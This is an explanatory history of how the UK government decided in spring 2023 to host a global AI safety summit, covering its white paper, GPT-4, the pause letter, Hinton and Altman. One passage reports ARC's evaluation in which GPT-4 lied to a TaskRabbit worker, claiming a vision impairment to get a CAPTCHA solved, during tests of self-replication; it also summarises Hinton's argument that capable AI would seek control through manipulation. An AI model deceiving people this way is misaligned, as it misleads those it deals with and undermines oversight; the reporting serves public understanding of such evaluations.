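# How Downing Street decided in spring 2023 to host a global AI safety summit

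## British AI policy before spring 2023 and who could call a summit

On 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the United Kingdom would host the first major global summit on artificial intelligence (AI) safety that autumn. The government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, included no month, venue or guest list.

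Ten weeks earlier the same government had published its main statement of AI policy, and the work plan in it did not include a summit. Both documents appeared after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A user types a question or an instruction in ordinary language, and the program writes an answer, a summary or computer code. Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, quotes the former prime minister's favourite measure of its spread, that the internet took seven years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months.

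ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. This is one kind of foundation model, a large AI model that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. One company trains the model and many others build products on it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In June 2023 the government counted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the three most advanced AI companies. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who see such a risk in AI are usually thinking of artificial general intelligence, a system, still hypothetical in 2023, that could match or outdo people at most intellectual work and might escape their control.

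### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented Parliament with a white paper on AI, the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). British governments use white papers to set out a policy, often for consultation, before they act or legislate. Donelan's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was seven weeks old. Sunak had created it in February by combining the old business department's science and innovation work with the culture department's digital work. According to Deciphr's *UK Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak on Investing More in AI Safety Research*, he described the new department in a podcast interview that June as a signal of the government's commitment to innovation. The Deciphr text is a set of machine-made notes, so it is a weak source for his exact words.

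The policy rested on five principles. AI systems should be safe and secure, people should be able to find out how they work, their results should be fair, somebody should be accountable for them, and anyone harmed by a decision should have a way to challenge it. Existing regulators would apply these principles, each in its own field. In the government's example, a fictional recruitment firm whose software shortlists job applicants would use joint guidance from the regulators for equality, personal data and employment agencies. The government argued that a new regulator for AI as a whole would bring "complexity and confusion" and conflict with the work of existing regulators.

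The government's refusal to legislate was provisional. Donelan wrote in the foreword that it did not "initially" intend to introduce new laws. Ministers expected to place a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to the principles after a trial period and once Parliament had time, but they would drop this plan if the voluntary version worked well enough.

The government chose to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the same technology can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. A chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop does not need the rules that a similar chatbot needs in medical diagnosis. The government therefore relied on existing regulators who knew their sectors. Computer Weekly reported that in mid-March ministers had also accepted in full the recommendations of Patrick Vallance, the outgoing chief scientific adviser, who favoured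 a "light touch" on emerging technologies.

Foundation models were a problem for the framework because they have no single use. The UK government conceded that large language models were unlikely to fall directly within the remit of any one regulator. It nevertheless judged specific action on them "premature" and warned that placing too much legal responsibility on the companies that develop foundation models would hamper innovation. It did raise the possibility of tracking the computing power used to train models, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a certain size, but only in a case study with a consultation question attached. The framework therefore did least to regulate the handful of companies whose systems the summit would be about.

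Extreme risks took up very little room. The document runs to 127 numbered paragraphs plus boxes and annexes, and the main text mentions existential risk once, in a box about how government should assess risks across the economy. A new central team would monitor dangers that no single regulator owned, and these would include some of "high impact but low probability", such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence". AI-related biological threats were the other example. The next paragraph of the box explains that a pro-innovation approach means "tolerating a certain degree of risk". Elsewhere the government listed six illustrative harms: deepfake pornography, dangerous advice from a chatbot, biased credit scoring, intrusive household devices, disinformation and automated cyber attacks. All are real problems, and none is on the scale of a catastrophe for the species. (The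 online text carries a date of August 2023, after the summit announcement, but its correction slip lists changes only to consultation questions.)

The government had already written the idea into its policy and given it an owner, so what happened between March and June was more a change of priority than a discovery. The timetable is the clearest sign of how low the priority had been. The government planned to publish a draft register of AI risks for consultation twelve months or more after the white paper, which means spring 2024 at the earliest.

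The section on foreign policy was similarly unhurried. Britain would work through existing bodies, including the G7 group of large democracies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI, a forum of 29 countries. Much of the aim was commercial, because compatible rules would help British companies sell abroad. But the government did want to "lead the global conversation" on regulating foundation models, and a summit would later fit that ambition. It could also point to funding, including £900 million for computing facilities, and to a Foundation Model Taskforce, whose stated purpose in March was to build British capability and harness the technology's benefits. The public consultation on these plans ran until 21 June, and Sunak announced the summit two weeks before it closed.

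Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, noted critics' concern that existing British regulators would lack the power to curb AI's dangers. He added that companies might follow the European Union's stricter rules everywhere because its market is so large, in which case Britain would gain nothing from its lighter rules. Gill and Shepley (2023), in *Government*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, argued that October that a country with a light domestic regime could lack influence if Washington and Brussels agreed prescriptive rules together. They also thought there was little to gain from regulating AI development more strictly at home than international standards required, since developers could move elsewhere. If so, a government could do little to influence the leading AI companies except by working internationally.

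### "Win the race"

Jeremy Hunt, the chancellor of the exchequer and an early enthusiast for AI, made the economic case most bluntly. In January 2023 he told his audience that ChatGPT had written his opening lines, according to the text of *Chancellor Jeremy Hunt's speech at Bloomberg*. FE News' *Chancellor sets out long-term vision to grow the economy* reported that he used the speech to present technology as one of Britain's growth sectors.

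Hunt made his better-known remark in the spring, at a London launch event for Politico's technology coverage, according to City AM's *Jeremy Hunt throws out concerns over job losses*. A Politico post reproduced in HuffPost UK's *Jeremy Hunt Dismisses Fears AI Will Lead To Mass Jobs Losses* (2023) dates the event to 19 April 2023 or very shortly before. He was answering a question in a public conversation, not giving a budget speech. Hunt argued that Britain could not opt out of AI because countries that did not share its values were investing massively in it: "I think we have to win the race". In the same sentence, he said Britain should then be "super smart" about regulation, so that AI would be a force for good.

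Quoting only the first half makes Hunt sound more reckless than he was, but he did put winning first and regulation second, three weeks after Elon Musk and a group of AI experts had called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems. He also dismissed the fear that AI would take middle-class jobs ("I just don't buy that"). In mid-April, Hunt, the second most powerful minister in the government, was still talking about AI in public chiefly as a cure for slow growth.

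### Who could decide

A British prime minister can offer to host an international meeting without a vote in Parliament, because foreign relations fall largely under the royal prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise in the Crown's name without needing a statute. Parliament has a formal role when a government wants to change the law, ratify a treaty or obtain money, and MPs can question ministers about anything. For a prime minister who wanted to be seen to act on AI within months, a summit was much quicker than legislation, which had to wait for parliamentary time.

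The harder limits were practical. Other leaders had to agree to come, and somebody had to organise the event. Sunak discussed the difficulty of organising it in *AI's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. He recalled "a little bit of pushback internally" from people who doubted that Britain could stage a summit on a new subject in about six months. By his account, nobody claimed a right to stop it.

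Several groups around a prime minister can shape such a decision before it becomes public. Downing Street, or No 10, is the prime minister's office, and it is small compared with the large departments. Its private office consists of career civil servants who manage papers, sit in on meetings and pass the prime minister's decisions to the rest of government. If anyone recorded when Sunak chose to hold a summit, it was probably one of them. The Policy Unit, which includes both political appointees and officials, follows the work of departments and develops its own proposals. Political advisers, whom the civil service calls special advisers, owe their jobs to the minister who appoints them. They can give partisan advice and convey the minister's wishes, but they are not allowed to authorise public spending.

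Organising a summit also requires a diplomat. Each G7 leader has a personal negotiator, known as a sherpa, who prepares the annual G7 summit and negotiates its text with the other leaders' sherpas, and so already has contacts in the most important capitals. Sunak credits his "sherpa team" with touring governments and companies to win support for the AI summit once work on it had begun. DSIT had the AI specialists and was responsible for AI policy, and it would have to reconcile any new initiative with the white paper it had just published.

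Sunak had been prime minister since October 2022. His chief of staff throughout his premiership was Liam Booth-Smith, a political adviser who had worked for him at the Treasury and had also worked in No 10 under Boris Johnson. The Bennett School's *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith* describes his work as setting priorities and aligning ministers and departments behind a limited number of outcomes. At DSIT, Chloe Smith took over in late April while Donelan was on maternity leave. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Smith attended Sunak's meeting with the heads of three AI companies on 24 May as technology secretary. Donelan, who had put her name to the white paper, was therefore not running the department in the weeks before the announcement, although its officials stayed in place.

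Sunak now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and Booth-Smith is head of external affairs at Anthropic. Their recollections are often the only evidence from people who took part in the discussions, but both have reasons to remember the companies' role kindly.

Formal power is also not enough. Sunak told Elliott that a prime minister can drive only "a handful of personal priorities" from Downing Street, and that only this kind of push will change something as large as a country's response to AI. His own five priorities in early 2023 were to halve inflation, grow the economy, reduce debt, cut hospital waiting lists and stop small boats carrying migrants across the Channel. AI was not among them, except as a possible aid to growth.

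### Sunak's own record on AI

Sunak later told Tools and Weapons that he had thought about AI before he became prime minister, having spent part of his career in California, and that he wanted Britain to position itself well. Fortune (2026) describes him as a Stanford MBA graduate and former Goldman Sachs analyst, which makes his familiarity with Silicon Valley plausible. His record as chancellor, the post he held before Hunt, is better evidence of his interest in AI than his biography.

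The best evidence is Sunak's speech to the Conservative Party conference on 4 October 2021, which FE News printed in full in *The role of AI in the Conservative Party plans* (2021). Sunak called AI the latest general-purpose technology, after the steam engine, the computer and the internet. He said that if it raised productivity by the average of those three, it would be worth around £200 billion a year to the British economy. He promised 2,000 AI scholarships for disadvantaged young people and twice as many places on a fellowship scheme for leading AI researchers. Times Higher Education put the cost at £34 million in *Rishi Sunak unveils £34 million for AI research and bursaries* (2021). According to Deciphr, he also took credit in the June 2023 podcast for more funding for courses that retrain graduates from non-scientific subjects in AI.

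Sunak was therefore talking about AI fourteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and by the summer of 2023 he could fairly say that he had been doing so for nearly two years. In the 2021 speech, he discussed AI in terms of money and skills and said nothing about its dangers. The only fears he warned against were those that make politicians timid, including "fear of the future". The speech is evidence of an early interest in AI but not of early concern about its safety, though one conference speech cannot rule out private worries.

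## Public warnings about AI from ChatGPT to May 2023

Most of the events that led newspapers and politicians to treat AI as a safety issue took place in the nine weeks from mid-March to mid-May 2023. Most of the people involved worked in North America, and nearly all of what they said came too late to influence the white paper of 29 March.

### GPT-4

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger successor to the model behind ChatGPT. In *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, Guzman (2023) described the release as the latest move in an increasingly heated competition among technology companies.

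The headline result in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a test for would-be American lawyers. That put GPT-4 in roughly the top tenth of candidates, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, in the bottom tenth. On a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, up from 70% for GPT-3.5. It did poorly on other tests, solving 3 of 45 hard programming problems and scoring 2 out of 5 in English literature, and OpenAI admitted that it still made up facts.

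GPT-4's bar exam ranking was too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups and placed it at the 68th percentile of people sitting the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers. Its written answers did worse still. But the 85-point rise in score from one model to the next does not depend on the comparison group, and the speed of improvement was what alarmed people in the weeks that followed.

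OpenAI described GPT-4's training data only in general terms, as a mixture of publicly available material, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other organisations. It cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding further details, including the model's size and the computing power used to train it. Ministers and others outside the company therefore had to rely on OpenAI for most of what they knew about how it had made GPT-4. OpenAI said it had forecast one overall measure of the model's performance from much smaller models, some trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power, but acknowledged that certain specific abilities remained hard to predict.

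The technical report also described the model's dangers at length. OpenAI had asked more than 50 outside experts to try to provoke harmful behaviour from the model. Testers put the same questions about weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI judged that people without scientific training would gain most from this. It also reported that many answers were vague, impractical or wrong, and that testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances. An attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment, and the testers did not estimate how likely anyone was to try.

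The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group, tested whether GPT-4 could spread and gather resources without human help. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, write out its reasoning and delegate work to copies of itself. The group then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more and set up more copies of itself.

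In one test, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason in writing, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then replied that it needed help because of a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

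That story spread more widely than ARC's conclusion that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating on its own. The conclusion was preliminary, because ARC had not tested the final version and had not been able to give the model extra training for the task.

### The letter asking for a pause

Two weeks after the release, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked the industry to pause this work. The institute is a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, and its founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The letter is dated 22 March, but Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, the day Donelan presented the white paper to Parliament.

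The institute wanted every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. Research on AI in general could continue.

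The institute argued that laboratories were racing to build systems that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that decisions with such large consequences should not rest with "unelected tech leaders". It held that developers should build powerful systems only once they had good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. OpenAI had written that independent review and limits on the growth of computing power might be important "at some point", and the institute replied that this point had already come.

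The institute called for new regulators dedicated to AI, which would oversee the most capable systems and large concentrations of computing power. Donelan had just rejected a new regulator on behalf of the British government, and had only raised the tracking of computing power as a question in a consultation.

The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks. Communications of the ACM noted that the chief executives of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google's parent company did not sign. Fortune reported over 1,100 signatures, and the number had passed 27,000 by early May. Some of the early signatures were false. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling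 for a Pause* (2023) admitted that people had maliciously added names after the letter leaked early, and said the institute had since improved its checks.

Margaret Mitchell, who had previously overseen ethical AI research at Google, raised one practical objection, that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute reasonably replied that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, and that a pause could apply above a set threshold.

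Mitchell's other objection was about priorities, and it came up again after every later warning that spring. With Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, she had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Google and Gebru had parted in 2020 after a dispute over the paper. When the institute listed it among the research supporting the letter, its four authors were furious. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their complaint that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. In the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms of AI are already present and result from the acts of people and companies, and that regulators should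 concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

*A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, set out the objection in more detail, pairing each danger in the letter with an existing problem. The institute feared floods of machine-made propaganda, but the article said that spreading disinformation was harder than writing it and that the real trouble was people trusting careless output. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. In response to the institute's fear that all jobs would be automated, the article said that companies were already using artists' work without paying for it. In response to the fear of losing control of civilisation, it said that hackers could already extract confidential details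 from almost every chatbot on the market. It also said that exaggerating the power of these systems helped the companies that sold them.

AI Snake Oil recommended rules that varied by application, modelled on product safety and consumer protection. Donelan had proposed something similar in the white paper, so a minister who agreed with the critics on this point had little reason to change its basic design, though the critics would have wanted far more enforcement.

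Tegmark replied to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and the institute pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and other measures against present harms. This answered the charge of indifference to present harms, but not the charge that the warnings took up politicians' limited attention. AI Snake Oil asserted that worry about distant catastrophe had diverted resources from urgent problems, but gave no figures.

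Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the institute had also cited, fit neither camp. She had argued that existing AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war by influencing how people make decisions. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters.

### Hogarth's essay

Ian Hogarth warned about AI in a Financial Times essay in mid-April. He was an investor in more than 50 AI companies and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, so he could hardly be dismissed as hostile to the technology. The essay, which Today in the Markets reposted as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, opens at a London dinner party that February, where AI researchers were discussing ChatGPT and the billions of dollars going into the field.

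Hogarth used the term "God-like AI" for an artificial general intelligence that could improve itself without limit. Longreads (2023) quotes his warning that it could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". He argued that AI systems still needed people in order to learn, but that at some point somebody would work out how to remove people from the process, and by then it might be too late to act.

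Hogarth did not think well-meaning companies could solve the problem alone. He cited Anthropic, in which he held a small stake. In 2021, 42 per cent of its team worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, but he thought it was in the same race as its rivals. He wanted governments to regulate the leading developers heavily and eventually turn them into something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory. In the meantime, he thought legislators should question company heads under oath about their timelines and the security problems they had found.

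In its case against the pause letter, AI Snake Oil argued that governments could not contain language models as they contain nuclear weapons, because the models are far cheaper to build, the know-how is widespread, and a reasonably capable one already ran on a laptop. This is a good argument against trying to recall existing models, but a weaker one against Hogarth's plan, which targeted the few companies that could afford to train the next and much larger ones.

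Hogarth expected that only a catastrophe would make governments take the danger of AI seriously. On 21 May, in Novara Media's *God-Like AI Is Closer Than You Think. Aaron Meets Ian Hogarth* (2023), he was still saying that political elites had ignored it. Sunak announced the summit about two weeks later, although no catastrophe had occurred, and his government soon chose Hogarth to lead its Foundation Model Taskforce.

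### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton announced his departure from Google in the New York Times on 1 May. Hinton, a 75-year-old British-Canadian, had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for the neural network research that made systems like ChatGPT possible. He told the newspaper that he now regretted his work. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he gave his age as one reason for retiring and said he had no quarrel with Google, which he called "very responsible". He added that his praise would be more credible once he no longer worked there.

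Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain, but Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his view. His main reason was that digital systems can share what they learn. Many copies of one model can run on different machines, each learning something separately, and all of them can then share the knowledge at once, whereas humans have to teach one another slowly. He compared the copies to 10,000 people who automatically knew whatever any one of them had learnt.

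Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton took his argument a step further at a conference two days later, to explain why AI could be dangerous. A system that pursues a complicated goal works better if it can set itself smaller goals, he said. Having more control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to seek control even if nobody had asked it to. It would not need robots, because a system much cleverer than people could learn from everything they had written about manipulation and persuade them to act on its behalf. Hinton was worried about future systems. Of the existing ones he told the BBC, "Right now, they're not more intelligent than us, as far as I can tell."

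Hinton did not support a pause. He expected AI to do more good than harm in the short term and thought that China would take the lead if the United States stopped. He thought governments should keep the technology under control, but claimed no expertise in how to do it. He saw one reason for hope, that all countries had a motive to cooperate because a takeover by machines would be bad for every one of them. A British government that wanted growth from AI could agree with nearly all of this, but not with a demand to stop work.

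Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, sharply criticised Hinton. She had organised Google employees against a Pentagon contract and says the company forced her out in 2019, which Google disputes. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she said Hinton had not supported Gebru, Mitchell and others when they took risks to raise concerns inside Google. He had recently called Gebru's concerns less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker replied that the harms already falling on black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure work were existential for them, and that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from the handful of corporations that decided what AI was for.

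Her criticism of Hinton's record does not show whether he was right about the technology. On the technology itself, she saw no evidence that large models had "the spark of consciousness", and noted that people could still unplug the servers. But Hinton's argument about control requires only that a system be good at reaching goals, not that it be conscious. Her point about corporate power is stronger, and it also applies to a summit whose organisers would need those corporations to attend.

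The British press covered Hinton extensively. *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), an interview in the Spectator, a magazine widely read by Conservatives, reported that Hinton had been unable to sleep for months and compared the new systems to aliens who "speak very good English". The BBC also asked Matt Clifford for comment. Clifford, the chairman of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder, was speaking in a personal capacity. He saw "enormous upside" in AI but called for heavy and urgent investment in its safety and control. A few months later he was helping to run the summit as Sunak's representative.

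### Altman in the Senate

On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, along with Christina Montgomery of IBM and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the committee's official record, begins with the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, playing a recording that imitated his voice. Software trained on his speeches had produced the sound, and ChatGPT had written the words.

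Blumenthal told the hearing that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had an obligation to do better. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, wondered whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. The senators' opening remarks mainly concerned harms other than extinction. Blumenthal listed disinformation, housing discrimination, harassment of women and fraud by voice cloning, and said his biggest nightmare was the loss of millions of jobs. Present harms were still on the agenda in Washington, despite the fears of the pause letter's critics.

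Altman asked for regulation, calling government intervention "critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023). PYMNTS quotes him as saying, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted his support for licensing requirements, and Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023) records that he also backed the idea of a national AI regulator. He reasoned that regulators should concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI. He also favoured an international agency.

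A licence also keeps out competitors. A company that already has the money, lawyers and safety staff to satisfy a regulator may benefit from rules that a newcomer cannot afford to meet. According to GeekWire, senators at the hearing raised a related worry about Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Altman may still have been sincere, since a rule can be good for both the public and an incumbent, but his commercial interest makes his testimony weak evidence of how dangerous the technology was.

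Some of Altman's critics also wanted regulation. On 22 May, Fortune (2023) reported that Gebru was among those urgently calling for it and that she had described AI as a modern gold rush. These critics disagreed with Altman about which harms the rules should address and how much say the companies should have in writing them. On 30 May, Altman and Hinton signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, which had more than 350 signatories (Goudarzi, 2023).

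### Which warnings reached ministers

No 10 declined to explain why Sunak's language on AI had changed. The Guardian listed ChatGPT, Hinton's warnings and the G7 as influences, but not the pause letter, Hogarth's essay or Altman's testimony.

When Hunt was still talking about winning the race in April, ChatGPT had been out for four and a half months and GPT-4 for one month. Neither release alone can explain why the government's tone changed in the following weeks, although ministers may have been slow to take in what officials were telling them. Hinton's resignation came at the right time and suited a government that wanted to take the risk seriously without opposing the technology, but that does not prove it changed Sunak's mind.

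In November, after the summit, Clifford gave an official account to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He said that when Sunak decided to hold the summit, powerful systems such as ChatGPT were already in public use, and their abilities had surprised their developers. Companies were expected to release models in 2024 that had cost between 10 and 100 times as much to train as GPT-4, which was rumoured to have cost about $60 million. More investment reliably produced more capable models, but nobody could predict what those models would be able to do, and almost anyone would be able to use them.

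Clifford's answer was largely the argument that OpenAI's own report had made possible in March by describing overall progress as predictable and particular abilities as unpredictable. He did not mention Hinton, although he had commented on Hinton's resignation for the BBC at the time. But the committee's chairman had asked him to define safety, not to say who had persuaded the prime minister.

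## What advisers, officials and think tanks told the government

On 24 April 2023, Sunak and Donelan announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new unit of officials and industry experts. They also named Matt Clifford to advise them on setting it up, a week before the BBC asked him about Hinton's resignation. Several groups had already asked for something like the taskforce, so it is the best case for studying the effect of outside advice.

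### The Foundation Model Taskforce

Ministers first mentioned the taskforce in March, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of Britain's foreign and security strategy. The government announced the funding in an April press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. The taskforce would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It would spend its budget on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying such models for public services, where the first trials would begin within six months. A permanent chair would follow in the summer.

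The government said it had modelled the unit on the taskforce that obtained Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The comparison was much more about how the unit would work than what it was for: it would move fast, bring in people from industry and stay close to the prime minister. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023), a June report published jointly by Tony Blair and William Hague, pointed out that the vaccine taskforce had one clear job, to buy vaccines as soon as possible. It suggested that an AI taskforce would first have to find out what its job was, and that ministers should not define the mission too early.

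In April the taskforce's main job was to build "sovereign" capability in foundation models, meaning capability under national control, and to make Britain globally competitive. The government predicted faster diagnosis and drug discovery, and less paperwork for teachers. Donelan called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop" and said the taskforce would prioritise them, because people and businesses would then trust the technology enough to use it. A hospital, for example, needs to know that a chatbot will not invent a diagnosis. In the announcement, neither Sunak nor Donelan raised the separate question of whether the next model could help somebody make a weapon, and neither mentioned a summit.

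Outsiders read the announcement the same way. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) described a unit dedicated to British sovereignty and competitiveness. In a forum post, *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, Pieters (2023) thought the main motive was to speed up economic growth.

By the summer the taskforce had a different job. Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth as its chair in June, after announcing the summit, and spoke of "leadership in AI safety and development", according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In September, the unit, which had just become the Frontier AI Taskforce, published its first progress report (2023). In it, Hogarth described the mission Sunak had given him as building a research team to "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". The report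 contained no plans for a British model. The taskforce's partners included ARC Evals, which had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on tests of this kind. Its director, Ollie Ilott, had previously run the domestic side of Sunak's private office.

The taskforce therefore moved away from building and towards testing at about the same time as the government decided on a summit. The two changes probably had much the same causes, and neither was yet visible in late April.

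### Where the idea of a taskforce came from

The earliest documented advice on foundation models came from the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised ministers. In December 2022, within about a month of ChatGPT's release, it sent them a memo urging rapid action to build national capability. The following April, an AI Council subgroup led by Neil Lawrence wrote a follow-up briefing, *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023), welcoming the taskforce and suggesting what it should do.

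The subgroup worried mainly about dependence, because only a few large companies could afford to develop the biggest models. It warned that without national capability Britain would face a technology gap that became harder to close every year. It listed seven functions for government, the first of which was a "proving ground" for rigorously testing what models could and could not do. Others included helping British companies grow, making the public sector an early customer, working with allies and securing access to advanced systems for national security.

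The AI Council recommended testing from the beginning, but the dangers it listed were bias, false information, misuse of data, monopoly, job losses, harm to vulnerable communities and malicious use, not extinction. It also wrote that foundation models did not display the kind of intelligence people expect from humans. Its advice was closer to the taskforce as planned in April than to the one Hogarth was running in September.

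Blair and Hague (2023) had asked for something similar on 22 February in *A New National Purpose*, the first of their two reports. Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and Hague, a former Conservative leader and foreign secretary, presented science and technology as a cause both parties could share. They wanted the government to lead the development of "sovereign general-purpose AI systems" for public services, with the focus it had given to Covid vaccines.

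One small sign of a connection is a similar claim about productivity growth. Blair and Hague cited MIT research suggesting that wide use of AI tools in research and development could triple the rate of productivity growth. In an April press release, the UK Government claimed that broad adoption of foundation models could triple national productivity growth, without limiting the claim to research and development. Whoever drafted the release may have read Blair and Hague or found the same research elsewhere.

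The Cabinet discussed AI in the week before the announcement, around the time Hunt told Politico's audience that Britain had to win the race. According to the UK Government's published summary, which any minister could have endorsed in March, ministers agreed that AI could transform the country, that the public had to have confidence in it, and that regulation should keep people safe without preventing innovation.

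### Clifford

Clifford had the best-documented access to Sunak of any outside adviser. He had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and personally knew the heads of the leading AI companies. In TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024), he said he thought he could contribute because governments had established ways of talking to one another but, until 2023, none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic.

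TIME credits Clifford with helping to design the taskforce that spring, while his own website says he led the design work. The April announcement supports both versions, since it named him adviser to the prime minister and the technology secretary on this subject. None of these sources records what he advised, or whether he favoured testing over building from the start or changed his mind along with the government.

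Clifford says he led the summit's preparations and negotiations, but does not claim to have proposed it. That work came later. Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023) reported his appointment, with the former diplomat Jonathan Black, on 10 August. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, he said he had worked on the summit for only ten weeks, plus two weeks of handover afterwards. He attributed much of what Britain did in 2023 to Sunak's belief that the time to act was limited and that Britain was small and nimble enough to use it. He also thought it mattered that Google DeepMind was based in Britain, because ministers could talk to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

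As an adviser, Clifford had reasons to credit the prime minister who appointed him, so this does not prove that the idea was Sunak's. He could also have discussed a summit with No 10 months before he was working on one. But people rarely play down their part in a success, and he had every opportunity to say he had suggested it. He was certainly in touch with the government in the weeks that mattered. By early June he was prominent enough for a television interview about AI's dangers to produce headlines, which he then disowned, as the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns* records.

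### Rajkumar

Of the advisers, Nitarshan Rajkumar has the most direct claim to credit for the summit. An AI researcher, he paused his doctorate at Cambridge to join DSIT in April 2023. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce report that when he arrived in June, Rajkumar, who had three years' experience in the field, was the only frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Hogarth also said Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts to invest in frontier AI safety.

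Hogarth published that tribute three months after the announcement, so it is fairly good evidence that Rajkumar had influence, but only later sources connect him to the summit. When Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, he wrote that he had spent two years creating the AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Summit and a national computing programme, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*, a profile from the institute where he became a visiting fellow, says he "co-created" the summit while he was senior policy adviser to the technology secretary.

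His former colleagues praised him warmly in the UKTN article, but for other things. Clifford credited him with Britain's progress in building expertise inside government, and Hogarth credited him with the institute. The dates also don't quite match. Two years before August 2024 is the summer of 2022, and UKTN says he had also advised DSIT's predecessor, but Hogarth says he joined in April 2023. Perhaps he advised the old department before he took a full-time post.

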